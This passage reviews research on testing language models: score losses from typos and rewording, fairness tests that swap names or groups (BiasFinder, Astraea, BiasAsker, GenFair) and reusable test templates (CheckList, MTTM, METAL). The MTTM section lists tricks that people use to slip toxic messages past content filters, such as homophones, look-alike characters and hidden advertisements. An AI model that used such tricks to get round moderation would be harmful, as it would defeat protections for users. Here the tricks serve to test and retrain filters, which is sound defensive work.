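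Every change except padding lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, including spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude's by only 0.2. The loss is oddly even, and the individual changes may not be responsible for it. A difference in settings between batches of runs could produce the same pattern, and one run per condition is not enough to rule that out.

The HumanEval results should be interpreted differently because the questions contain code, and a split word that a reader would ignore in prose can make that code invalid. Word-level changes cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%, largely because the model copied split words into its program, where a name such as "numbe r" is an error.

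Other recent tests also found that typos lower accuracy. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on sorting user requests by purpose. The model that scored highest on unaltered text lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as a later version of the same model. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text. Heavy typos lowered their accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 points, with smaller drops for larger models.

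### Changes in ranking

Romanou and colleagues also ranked six open-weight models on each task before and after a change. In 63% of cases, a single change altered the ranking. This counts any alteration, so two nearly equal models trading places matters as much as a collapse of the leader. The rank correlation is more informative:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1. With six models, swapping two neighbours gives 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94. Without solved examples, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. Most changes therefore caused a few small swaps, while padding rearranged the ranking substantially.

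One remedy is to publish a range with each score. *The Wording Effect* (2026) criticises earlier paraphrase studies because they report that outputs change but do not give such a range.

### Does reasoning or a newer model help?

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results may understate its ability. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning on questions altered with typos, deleted stop words and extra spaces. Accuracy fell by 2.79 points without reasoning (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%). In both cases, the number of errors rose by about a third. A GPT-5 judge also rated the reasoning slightly lower on altered questions, which suggests that the changes affected the reasoning as well as the final answer.

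Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested the newer GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off and with it set to high. They changed one letter in a tenth of the words and averaged the results over four benchmarks. Replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard lowered accuracy by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with it, although accuracy on the unaltered text was almost the same in both modes. The difference between the modes is uncertain because the test used subsets of only 100 examples, but the results give no sign that reasoning solves the problem.

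Some of the loss may not be model error, because these typos could fall on numbers. If a typo turns 12 into 21, the official answer no longer fits the problem. Of the arithmetic problems that four open models had solved in clean form, the models answered 77% incorrectly when swapped letters or digits affected a number and 33% when they did not. Brittlebench avoids such changes by keeping typos out of equations and mathematical expressions.

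Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also studied why typos lower accuracy so much. A typo can break a familiar word into rare word pieces. Length is not the cause, because adding fillers such as "um" lengthened the text but barely affected accuracy. Where the typo occurs also matters. In problems with an irrelevant added sentence, misspelling the part needed for the solution lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for misspelling the irrelevant sentence.

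PromptRobust suggested that altered words draw the model's attention away from the words that matter. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving four models the attention pattern from the clean text while leaving the typos in place. Accuracy fell further in three of them, so correcting the attention alone is not enough. Restoring both the attention and the clean words recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models.

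Stronger models than Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have since appeared, but the available tests of them measure other things. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of imaginary creatures and includes five rewordings of its prompt. GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07, and three of the five rewordings changed the ranking of the three models tested. Chance could explain some of this, because there were only ten responses per wording. One rewording also says that the creature "evolved" on its planet, which might reasonably lead to a different answer.

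*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used repeated runs, which Brittlebench lacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 262 checked paraphrases four times each, in scenarios such as rain falling on both a dog and a painting. With paraphrasing, the share of responses that put a particular subject first fell from 14.7% to 11.7%. The 95% interval for the change was −6.3 to +0.3 points, so the paraphrases may have had no effect on the average.

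### Is the model at fault, or the scoring?

A scoring program may fail to recognize a correct answer in an unexpected form. If the wording of a prompt changes the form of the answer, the model will seem to know less under some wordings than others. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording arises this way.

They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the instructions and answer format. They scored the answers first by conventional methods, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer options, and then with another language model that judged whether each answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.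 For four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between versions rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Good scoring does not require a language model. On a set of maths problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings almost as stable as the judge's. The gain from using the judge also varied between benchmarks. On GPQA, the judge raised the correlation for the same four models from 0.15 to only 0.50.

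Answer format also seems to affect the Brittlebench results. Models had to put their choice inside an answer tag so that a program could extract it. With solved examples and quotation marks in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the program probably failed to find many of its answers. Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.8% on unaltered GSM8K problems, whereas Zhu, Zhang and colleagues measured 95% for the same model on a sample of 100. Claude's accuracy on unaltered questions was 78.6% in the main results but 92.0% in the reasoning experiment, which excluded questions with unreadable answers. The exclusion may explain only part of that gap, because the two averages may also weight the benchmarks differently.

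An unreadable answer is still a failure for a developer whose software has to read it, but the failure is one of format, and a more tolerant scoring program could fix it. This objection is strongest against the padding results, where the largest drops occurred, and weaker for typos, which Hua and colleagues did not test. Their finding that rewording has little effect on average accuracy agrees with Brittlebench's small losses from paraphrasing on every model except GPT-5.

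Average scores can stay stable across rewordings while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check 600 answers from each benchmark, covering 50 questions in all 12 versions. Even with people doing the scoring, only 73% of the questions had answers that were right in every version or wrong in every version, and on GPQA the figure was 52%. For the rest, the wording changed whether the answer was correct. Sadrieh found a similar pattern in four models. A given wording was rarely best or worst for every example, and 54% of the variation for individual examples came from the particular pairing of wording and example.

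Wording affects models' answers, but the gains and losses largely cancel out in the average score on a benchmark. Someone comparing two models on a whole benchmark may therefore need little more than careful scoring, though anyone relying on the answer to a single question has more reason to worry about how they phrase it.

### What random noise can show about the worst case

PromptRobust searches for changes to an instruction that lower a model's score, while Brittlebench adds typos and spaces at random and reports the average drop from the most damaging type of word-level change it tried. For Claude, that drop was 6.49 points. Searching for the worst typo in each question could find a much larger drop.

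In the invented table, each version has an accuracy of 50%, but only question A is answered correctly in all four. If an opponent could choose the version separately for each question, accuracy would be 25%. Sadrieh describes an experiment in which Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45.5 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B, which scored 9.4% with the worst. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) adds that the worst prompts are often hard to predict.

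Random tests can put an upper bound on how common failures are. Suppose a tester tries n random variants of a question and the model gets all of them right. If a share p of all variants causes an error, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 200 correct answers and no errors, the tester can be fairly confident that fewer than 1.5% of variants cause an error. That is reassuring for a user who types the question once. But if the true share were 1.5%, someone who tried another 200 random variants would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that causes an error, and a search guided by the model's responses could need fewer attempts.

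The worst wording also differs between models. The instructions that lowered ChatGPT's scores the most in PromptRobust lowered the average scores of Flan-T5-large and UL2 by at most 8%.

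## BiasFinder and GenFair: changing the person described to test fairness

A fairness test changes who a text is about, whereas the tests described so far change how the text is written. The tester replaces a name, a pronoun or a stated group, leaves the rest of the text alone, and checks that the program's output stays the same. A program fails if it labels a review positive when the review praises Jake but negative when the same review praises Julia.

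The requirement comes from an idea that Kusner and colleagues called counterfactual fairness: a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *BiasFinder*, turned it into a metamorphic relation. Let p(x) be the protected features of a text, such as the gender of the person it describes, n(x) everything else in the text, and f(x) the model's output:

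if n(x₁) = n(x₂) and p(x₁) ≠ p(x₂), then f(x₁) = f(x₂)

It is hard to change only the person a sentence describes. If a program swaps "Jake" for "Julia" but leaves "his" and "he" in place, the sentence stops making sense, and the model's label may change because of the mismatch rather than the person's gender.

### From a film review to a test

Earlier testers avoided this problem by writing short sentences themselves. The Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEC), for example, fills 11 templates such as "[person] feels [emotion]" with names and with phrases like "my daughter". BiasFinder makes its templates from real reviews and tweets. One review of the film *Never Been Kissed* contains the words "Drew Barrymore is excellent again, she plays her part well." For gender, the program works as follows:

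1. It finds the names of people in the text, and groups all expressions that refer to the same person. Here the group is "Drew Barrymore", "she" and "her".
2. It discards the text unless exactly one such group refers to a person, and unless every expression in that group is a name, a gendered pronoun or a phrase built on a gendered noun, such as "that guy from Blade Runner". The software that groups expressions sometimes splits one person into two, and half of the references would then keep the old gender.
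3. It replaces each expression with a slot: "[name] is excellent again, [she/he] plays [her/his] part well."
4. It fills the slots with 30 male and 30 female names and the matching pronouns. The names are the most frequent American ones in a database, after removal of any name that both sexes use anywhere in the world.
5. It submits every version to the model, and records each pair of a male and a female version that receive different labels.

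Two variants of the program test other attributes. One replaces an occupation with each of 79 others, first deleting any adjective so that "race car driver" does not become "race car secretary". The other changes the person's apparent country of origin, using one male and one female name per country.

### What BiasFinder found

Asyrofi and colleagues trained five models related to BERT on IMDB film reviews and again on tweets. They compared BiasFinder with EEC and with MT-NLP, a program that alters existing sentences. They report the number of differing pairs but no rates, so the last column below divides that number by the number of sentences each tool generated and by the number of models.

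| Data | Tool | Sentences generated | Differing pairs, all models | Pairs per 100 sentences, per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BiasFinder | 153,866 | 42,349 | 5.5 |
| Film reviews | EEC | 8,400 | 22,942 | 55 |
| Film reviews | MT-NLP | 285,976 | 4,530 | 0.3 |
| Tweets | BiasFinder | 63,104 | 124,417 | 39 |
| Tweets | EEC | 8,400 | 2,110 | 5.0 |
| Tweets | MT-NLP | 59,462 | 4,028 | 1.4 |

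BiasFinder found the most pairs for every model. On film reviews, however, it generated far more text to find them, and the simple EEC sentences produced about ten times as many pairs per text. One possible reason is that a model trained on long reviews has low confidence in its prediction for a four-word sentence, so a different name is enough to change it. On tweets, BiasFinder produced more pairs per text than EEC.

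The number of pairs is also a poor measure of gender bias. A template with a name slot has 30 × 30 = 900 pairs of a male and a female version. If m₊ and m₋ are the numbers of male versions labelled positive and negative, and f₊ and f₋ the same for female versions, then:

differing pairs = m₊f₋ + m₋f₊

A model that labels all the male versions positive and all the female ones negative shows the clearest possible gender bias, and it produces 900 pairs. A model that reacts to individual names might label 15 male and 15 female versions positive. It treats the two genders identically but still produces 15 × 15 + 15 × 15 = 450 pairs. If a single male name changes the label and no other name does, the count is 30. The 7,723 pairs for BERT on film reviews could therefore come from as few as nine reviews, and some of the pairs may have nothing to do with gender.

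Comparing pairs of male names would help separate the effect of gender from the effect of changing the name, because a model that reacts to gender should change its prediction more often across genders than within one. BiasFinder counts only the pairs across genders. Its name filter may add to the problem, since names that only one sex uses anywhere tend to be unusual. One published example uses Benedetto and Elaisha in a review that calls a film "a piece of crap" and then gives it a score of 10. A model could label such a review positive or negative, whoever it describes.

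The totals are much larger for occupation, with 723,416 differing pairs on film reviews compared with 16,816 for country of origin. All 20 figures for individual models in these two categories are even, which suggests that the program counted each pair twice. The occupation texts are also the least natural. In one, the program replaced "driver" with "secretary" in the phrase "driver of the tour car". Two native English speakers rated samples of 384 texts for fluency on a scale from 1 to 3. Their average ratings were 3.00 for country, 2.61 for gender (compared with 2.03 for MT-NLP's gender texts) and 1.77 for occupation. Asyrofi and colleagues call 1.77 passable because it is above 1.5, which they describe as the middle of the scale, but the middle is 2.

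BiasFinder tests only sentiment analysis. Asyrofi and colleagues expected the method to work on other classifiers, such as spam or fake news detectors, but left this to future work. Little in the first four steps depends on sentiment. The fifth step compares labels, which open-ended answers do not have.

### Astraea: sentences from a grammar

*Astraea* (Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2020) generates test sentences for three tasks from a grammar, a set of rules for assembling sentences from interchangeable parts. The tester marks one part as sensitive, and the program varies that part while choosing the others at random. For sentiment analysis, it produced "The CEO feels enraged" and "The cleaner feels enraged". Google's commercial language service scored the first −0.7 and the second +0.6, wrongly rating the second as positive.

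The second task is coreference resolution, in which a program works out what a pronoun refers to. In a text where a farmer was passing by and then told a baker something, the AllenNLP system linked "he" to the farmer but failed to link "she" to the farmer. The third task is to fill in a missing word. Soremekun and colleagues needed about an hour to write and check the first grammar, and less than half an hour to adapt it to each new task.

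Across 18 systems, about 102,000 of 573,000 tests (18%) ended in a violation. The program works in two phases, and the second favours words that caused violations in the first, so the 18% rate is not an estimate of how often ordinary sentences cause violations. The rate in the random first phase was 13%.

Astraea also identifies the words responsible. It calculates the share of tests with each word that failed, x, and compares it with the median over all words of that kind:

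anomaly index = (x − median) / (median distance from the median)

An index above 2 or below −2 marks an outlier. In one coreference program, sentences containing "CEO" failed 98% of the time because the program linked "he" but not "she" to the CEO. The index for "CEO" was 6.5, while every other occupation stayed between −2 and 2. This is much more useful to a developer than a total, because it shows which word the program handles badly.

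Soremekun and colleagues then retrained models on sentences containing the worst words. Violations fell by an average of 76% on Astraea's own sentences and by 45% on Winogender, a separate set with different sentence structures. Evidently, only part of what the models learned carried over to sentences outside Astraea's grammar.

A commercial grammar checker accepted 97.4% of the sentences, but 205 people rated them 81% as meaningful as sentences written by humans.

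### BiasAsker: asking the chatbot directly

A chatbot doesn't return a label, so Wan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BiasAsker*, asked questions whose answers a program can classify. They collected 841 social groups and 8,110 properties from existing datasets of stereotypes and combined them freely, which let them test both familiar associations and ones that nobody had posted online.

One of the two kinds of bias measured is absolute bias, an open preference for one group. The program asks the chatbot whether group A is smarter than group B, which of the two is smarter, or why A is smarter, and records a failure if the chatbot agrees, picks one or offers an explanation. The tester has decided in advance that a good chatbot will not take sides, so the test does not compare outputs.

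To measure relative bias, the program asks about one group at a time ("Are tall people smart?"), calculates the share of questions on which the chatbot favours that group, and takes the variance of these shares across groups. ChatGPT, for instance, agreed that short people are smart on one of three questions, explaining that they have to use their brains more, but did not agree on any of the three about tall people. Random variation between answers also adds to the variance, so even a perfectly fair chatbot would score above zero.

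Wan and colleagues tested ten systems. GPT-3 showed absolute bias on 25.0% of questions and ChatGPT on 2.7%, but ChatGPT's relative bias was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.32 (both multiplied by 100). A test for open insults alone would have missed this relative bias. ChatGPT tended to favour groups that the other chatbots disfavoured, such as transgender people and old people. Wan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had trained it to avoid common forms of bias.

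The paper's headline figure is less reliable. The paper reports a maximum failure rate of about 32.8%, for Jovi, an assistant on Vivo phones. But the same table lists Jovi's rates for seven attributes, and they range from 0% for ability to 32.5% for age. An overall rate is a weighted average of the attribute rates, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The overall rates for two other phone assistants have the same problem, while those for GPT-3 and ChatGPT are consistent with their attribute rates.

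### GenFair and the tone of an answer

*GenFair* (2025) is a program for testing chat models on combinations of attributes, which tests of one attribute at a time can miss. A model might treat women and older people well in general but not older women. With five genders, six age bands and ten ethnic groups, there are already 300 combinations, so the program borrows three techniques from software testing to choose among them:

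- **Equivalence partitioning** divides possible values into classes that should behave alike, and tests examples from each class. A tester might use one person in their thirties to represent the whole decade.
- **Mutation** makes defined changes to a text to produce new ones, which gives more varied wording than a fixed template.
- **Boundary value analysis** picks values at the edges of a class, where programs often go wrong, such as ages just below and just above a legal limit.

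Eight metamorphic relations are used to produce a second version of each resulting text that describes a different person. The chat model answers both versions, and a BERT-based classifier labels the emotional tone of each answer. A difference in tone counts as a fault.

GenFair's fault detection rate was 0.73 on GPT-4 and 0.69 on Llama 3, compared with 0.54 and 0.51 for ordinary templates and 0.39 and 0.36 for Astraea. GenFair's developers tested a version of Astraea that they had rebuilt themselves. They did not run BiasFinder, although they criticise its narrow focus on sentiment analysis.

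A higher fault rate is better only if the faults are real, and some may not be. In the example for one of the eight relations, the second text changes a fact as well as the person, so a different tone may be appropriate. The paper also gives the temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its words, as 0.7 in one place and 0 in another. At 0.7, the tone could change between two answers to the same prompt.

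The classifier is another source of error. BiasFinder's results show that a BERT model's classification of a text can change when only a name or pronoun changes. Answers about a person often repeat that person's name or group, so the bias GenFair reports in the chat model may sometimes come from its own classifier. Removing these words from the answers before classifying them would reduce the risk.

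Comparing tone can also miss a difference that matters. Two people who ask what salary to request may receive equally cheerful answers with different figures, and the test would pass. But tone may reveal more than a positive or negative sentiment label. Reddy and colleagues found it more sensitive to fairness violations, according to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026). Meta-Fair, another generator in the survey, instead uses language models to judge whether two answers are inconsistent.

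### A failure rate of 79%

A fixed similarity score is another way to compare answers. Vasconcelos and Canedo's *A Fuzzing-Based Framework for Automated Ethical Risk Detection in Large Language Models* reported tests of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek in Brazilian Portuguese in August 2026. The study made 14,160 calls to the models, but its most striking result, a 79.17% failure rate on counterfactual fairness, comes from a small part of them. That test used 14 starting prompts about hiring, education, finance and healthcare, with 20 variants of each, on all three models. Of the resulting 840 pairs of answers, 665 failed.

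The two prompts in a pair differ in gender, ethnicity or age. A pair fails if the similarity between the answers is below 0.80 or if their positivity differs by more than 0.30. The median similarity was 0.8039, just above the threshold, so nearly half the pairs (400) fell below it. Fewer would have fallen below a threshold of 0.75.

Vasconcelos and Canedo base the 0.80 similarity threshold on the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines, which treats a selection rate for one group below 80% of another's as a sign of discrimination. But that rule compares hiring rates. A similarity of 0.80 between two long texts has no such meaning, and two answers can differ that much while recommending the same decision.

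Vasconcelos and Canedo do not report a baseline for how often the same prompt, sent twice, produces answers with a similarity below 0.80. If this happens often, most of these failures are ordinary variation. Another of their tests provides an approximate baseline. It changes details that should be irrelevant, such as a person's hobbies, pets or favourite food, and 70.00% of those pairs failed, even with slightly looser limits on similarity and positivity. The prompts differ and this test also counts changed decisions, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Still, if changing a pet causes nearly as many failures as changing an ethnicity, the 79% failure rate is weak evidence of discrimination.

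The irrelevant details did produce one worrying result, which is that the program detected a different decision in 478 of 1,080 pairs (44%). The program recognises decisions by matching words, so it can misread them, and some decisions might also change if the same prompt were run again. But applicants would still have reason to complain if their loans depended on chance, even if no group were worse off.

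### Do bare prompts miss bias?

Developers have trained chatbots to handle obvious questions about stereotypes, so a chatbot that scores well on them may not do as well in other uses. Wan and colleagues saw an early example in Microsoft's Chinese chatbot Xiaobing, which avoided saying which of two groups was more stupid but answered when they asked which was smarter. So they wrote positive versions of the properties in their dataset.

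Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, made this kind of rewording systematic. They used six relations to reword direct questions, keeping the meaning but making it harder for a model to recognise a test of bias. On 385 BiasAsker questions and six models, the relations revealed up to 14% more hidden bias than existing tools. Training the models on the original and reworded questions raised the share of safe answers from 54.7% to over 88.9%. These gains concern questions about groups, and a model that learns to decline such questions may still treat individuals unequally when making real decisions.

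Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models on hiring decisions by changing the apparent race and gender of job candidates. In simple prompts, instructions against bias had seemed to remove the differences between groups. With realistic details added, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to accept only the top 10% of applicants, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. The differences favoured Black and female candidates, so a test that looked only for harm to the groups that usually suffer discrimination would have missed them.

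A strict limit on places may matter because it forces the model to choose between qualified candidates. If it can approve them all, it has little opportunity to discriminate. A test with a bare prompt can therefore show that a model is biased, but passing this test is weak evidence of how the model will behave inside a company's software. Other parts of that software can also add bias. Zheng and colleagues describe work by Oliveira and colleagues on systems that look up documents before answering. In that work, small demographic changes broke up to a third of the relations, partly because the search step returned different documents.

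Short, simple test sentences have some advantages over realistic text. The EEC sentences exposed more differences per sentence than BiasFinder's film reviews. The cause of a failure is also easier to see in a two-line test than in a long hiring prompt, which contains many details that could interact with a name.

### When should the outputs be equal?

Suppose a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old, neither with symptoms or a family history, ask a chatbot which cancer screenings they need. A doctor would normally recommend bowel cancer screening only to the 60-year-old. A model that gives both the same advice passes the fairness test, even though the advice is wrong for one of them.

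The relation does not hold here because age affects the correct answer. Changing a person's age preserves the meaning when the task is to judge the sentiment of a film review, but not in this task. Medical coding, in which a program assigns standard diagnosis codes to clinical notes, has the same problem. Zheng and colleagues cite a study by Jaganathan and colleagues in which predictions got worse when demographic details were missing or altered. Some diagnoses apply only to one sex or are far more likely at certain ages, so the correct code may change when the patient's sex or age is changed.

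People can disagree about what the output should be even when no one's health is at stake. Soremekun and colleagues gave BERT the sentence "The doctor took a plane to [blank] hometown." BERT gave "his" a probability of 70.0% and "her" 17.9%. For a nurse, it gave "her" 69.1% and "his" 18.2%. One policy would require "his" and "her" to be equally likely in both sentences. Another would have the model match the workforce, in which women made up about 44% of American doctors and a large majority of nurses. A model that matches the workforce must treat the two sentences differently, which violates the first policy.

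BERT's figures for doctors are far from both standards, so the verdict is the same under either policy. Soremekun and colleagues leave the choice of policy to the user, who can set a tolerance τ and require only |f(a) − f(a′)| ≤ τ. In this example they allowed a gap of 50 percentage points, and BERT exceeded it by less than two points. A tolerance is useful for ignoring small, harmless differences, but it can't distinguish a justified large difference from an unjustified one.

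A tester can also compare specific features of the answers instead of their whole content. Vasconcelos and Canedo did this with requests for financial, legal or health guidance from people with different incomes, schooling and places of residence. A person with debts and a person with savings should not get the same financial advice, so the test compares how long the answers are, how many options they list and how encouraging they are. Overall, 55.44% of pairs failed, with failure rates ranging from 40% for Gemini to 72% for DeepSeek. This test is more sensible than requiring identical content, though answers may differ in length because some people's problems take longer to explain.

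The most direct reply is to write relations that specify when outputs should differ. Zheng and colleagues describe fairness tests as checks that outputs stay the same or change appropriately, and CheckList, a 2020 collection of test templates, already included tests for changes in an expected direction. For the screening question, a tester could require that the recommendations stay the same if only the patient's name changes, and that they include bowel cancer screening if the age changes from 25 to 60.

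The first rule keeps the main advantage of metamorphic testing, since the tester can apply it to any age without medical knowledge. The second requires someone who knows the guidelines, and a new rule for each attribute and kind of question. Testing for age bias in medicine therefore takes much more work than testing for name bias, and generating more sentences automatically does not remove that work.

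## METAL: one set of test templates for four qualities and six tasks

Writing a new rule for every attribute and kind of question is slow, so testers look for rules they can reuse on many tasks. METAL provides five general templates. A tester picks a template, a task and a perturbation, and the program applies the resulting relation to any number of texts. CheckList and MTTM had already used reusable relations to test language programs.

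### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, presented CheckList as a table for testers to fill in. Each row is an ability that most language tasks need, such as handling negation, names, typos or the order of events. Each column is a type of test:

- A **minimum functionality test** is a set of simple sentences with known labels. "The food is not poor", for example, should not count as negative.
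- An **invariance test** makes a change that should not affect the output. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should leave its sentiment the same.
- A **directional test** makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame." to such a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

Invariance and directional tests are both metamorphic relations. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote tests for sentiment analysis, duplicate questions and reading comprehension. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of the tests that changed a location and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase.

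They counted an invariance test as failed only if the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. This rule excludes near-ties, where the top labels have almost equal probabilities and almost any change to the input can change the answer. METAL compares only the answers, so it doesn't exclude these cases.

CheckList also tested fairness, using short sentences such as "I am a black woman". A BERT model trained on film reviews always labelled these sentences negative when the group named was black, atheist, gay or lesbian, and positive when it was Asian or straight. The commercial services labelled them all neutral, but the test is very easy, so passing it does not show that the services are fair.

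In a two-hour trial with 18 people, those given CheckList's list of abilities to test and its sentence templates wrote 13.5 tests on average and found 6.2 bugs worth investigating. Those given neither wrote 5.8 tests and found 2.2 such bugs. The trial used only minimum functionality tests, so it does not show whether relations are equally easy to write.

METAL does not cite CheckList, although CheckList had tested robustness and fairness on three tasks more than three years earlier. METAL mainly adds open-ended tasks and tests of non-determinism and efficiency.

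### MTTM

In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested filters that detect abuse, spam and pornography. They based their perturbations on how people evade such filters in practice. Three annotators read 2,000 messages from sources that included Twitter and the Chinese shopping site Taobao. They labelled 1,476 as toxic and judged that the writers of 121 had altered the text to get past a filter.

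From these 121 messages, the researchers derived eleven perturbations, each with an English and a Chinese version. The most common trick, used in 36.4% of the altered messages, was to replace a word with one that sounds the same, such as "nite" for "night". Other tricks included look-alike characters, words from another language, and an advertisement hidden among harmless sentences. Under each relation, a toxic message must still count as toxic after the change.

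The highest error rate for a single perturbation was 83.9% for Google's filter, 82.5% for Huawei's and 52.2% for Baidu's. The two Chinese filters almost never failed when the added characters were symbols such as asterisks, probably because they delete them before classifying the text.

Two people then rated 1,100 altered messages. They saw one message at a time, so they could not decode a garbled word by comparing it with the original. Their average rating was 4.51 out of 5 for whether the text was toxic and 4.12 for whether a real user might write it.

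Wang and colleagues also retrained a BERT filter with 300 of the messages that had fooled it. Error rates had ranged from 12% to 81% depending on the perturbation, and they fell to between 0% and 6%. Accuracy on ordinary messages barely changed (91.5% before and 91.2% after). But all 300 messages were toxic, so the filter may have learned to treat strange spelling as a sign of toxicity, and a test that alters only toxic messages would not reveal this. In *Exploring the METAL framework to test LLMs*, a contributor to METAL describes Google's language model PaLM making this mistake when it labelled harmless comments by Wikipedia editors as toxic after random characters had been added or letters replaced with digits.

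### The five templates

In METAL's formulas, M is the model, x the input text, q the instruction and P a perturbation. O is a set of further outputs for the same text, and D measures how far apart two outputs are.

| Template | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal output | M(x, q) = M(P(x), q) | A product review stays positive when "well-made" becomes "well-maed" |
| Different output | M(x, q) ≠ M(P(x), q) | The answer to a question about someone's gender changes when "he" becomes "she" |
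| Equality over a set | M(x, q) = o for every o in O | A comment gets the same toxicity label whichever group the user belongs to |
| Distance below a threshold | D(M(x, q), M(P(x), q)) ≤ α | A summary stays similar when the article contains synonyms |
| Distance over a set | D(M(x, q), o) ≤ α for every o in O | Repeated answers to one question stay close to the first |

The equality templates suit tasks with fixed labels, and the distance templates suit open-ended tasks. In efficiency tests, D is the difference in response time. Non-determinism tests use no perturbation.

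The different-output template is the weakest, because many changes of meaning don't change the correct label. Replacing "won" with "lost" in a match report reverses the result, but the topic is still sport, so a correct news classifier would violate the relation. The template also accepts any new output, even a wrong one. CheckList's directional tests are stricter because they specify the direction in which the output may change.

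The distance templates need a measure and a limit for each task. For question answering and summarization, Hyun and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.6, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which is poor at distinguishing synonyms from opposites. In their information retrieval task, the model lists the ten most important items in a text. The program pairs each item in the first list with the most similar item in the second and averages the differences in rank. If the top item reappears in third place, its difference is 2.

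The relation allows an average difference of up to 2. The same ten items in random order would average 3.3, so the limit is fairly loose. The published description also sets no minimum similarity for a pair, so a list of ten different items could pass if the closest matches happened to fall in the right order.

### The 13 perturbations

| Level | Meant to keep the meaning | Meant to change the meaning |
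|---|---|---|
| Characters | Replace, delete, add, swap or shuffle characters; add spaces; replace letters with digits | None |
| Words | Replace words with synonyms; add random words | Replace words with opposites |
| Sentences | Remove sentences | Replace sentences with dummy text |

METAL's thirteenth perturbation tests fairness by adding a sentence that states the gender, age, race or sexual orientation of the person using the model. It covers 21 groups. BiasFinder instead changes the person a text describes.

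Some of these classifications are doubtful. Removing a sentence from an article can remove the article's main point, and a good summary should then change. For open-ended tasks, METAL tests robustness only with the distance template, which requires similar outputs. Yet the results for information retrieval include tests that replace words with their opposites or sentences with dummy text. If the program required a similar list after such changes, some of the failures it counted were correct responses to the changed text.

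### The experiment

Hyun and colleagues tested PaLM, GPT-3.5 and a compressed version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The six tasks were sentiment analysis, news classification, toxicity detection, question answering, summarization and information retrieval. The 900 input texts, 600 for robustness and 300 for fairness, came from sources such as Amazon reviews and news sites.

The experiment has 273 relations, most of them variants of a few ideas. The 240 robustness relations come from ten perturbations for each of six tasks, with each perturbation produced once by ordinary program code and once by each of the three models. Fairness has 21 relations, one for each group, while non-determinism and efficiency have six each, one for each task.

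Hyun and colleagues estimate 42,000 requests per model in their December 2023 preprint and 67,800 in the version published in 2024. Both totals supposedly include five repetitions of every test. But 600 texts with 40 perturbed versions each require 24,000 requests, so five repetitions would require 120,000 for robustness alone. Unless the program skipped many combinations, it can't have repeated every test five times, so it is unclear how many runs each robustness figure is based on.

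### What the tests found

All three models were generally more robust on the classification tasks than on the open-ended ones. PaLM and GPT-3.5 had similar attack success rates. Llama 2 had the highest rate on every task except information retrieval, and its rate on summarization was 0.99.

That figure is a poor measure of how good the summaries were. A summary fails if the average similarity between its sentences and those of the first summary is below 0.6, even if it is equally accurate. If the program compares sentences in order, a summary that makes the same points in a different order can also fail. And because nearly every output fails, the test can't show which perturbations do the most damage.

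Llama 2's better result on information retrieval is also misleading. When the model could not interpret a request, it often returned the same stock recommendations or instructions. These outputs were similar enough to satisfy the relation, even though the model had not done the task.

For efficiency, Hyun and colleagues report differences in response time but no failure rate. PaLM's times were the most stable. Llama 2 ranged from about 2,500 seconds slower on the perturbed text to about 2,000 seconds faster. It ran on the researchers' own computer, and these differences may be due more to that computer, or to the length of the answers, than to the perturbations.

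### Fairness on three tasks

Hyun and colleagues tested fairness only on sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and question answering, so METAL covers 21 of the 24 possible combinations of quality and task. They argued that changing a news label from business to social matters less than changing whether a comment counts as toxic. This argument is reasonable for news labels but less so for the other two tasks they left out. If a model summarizes a medical leaflet differently for older readers, they may miss a warning that younger readers see.

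On question answering, the three models averaged a fairness ASR of about 0.9. The questions came from AskReddit, a forum where people ask strangers for opinions and stories. One question in the METAL data asks, "What's really bad for the body but people keep doing it?" Smoking and too little sleep are both good answers, but the similarity between the two texts could easily be below 0.6.

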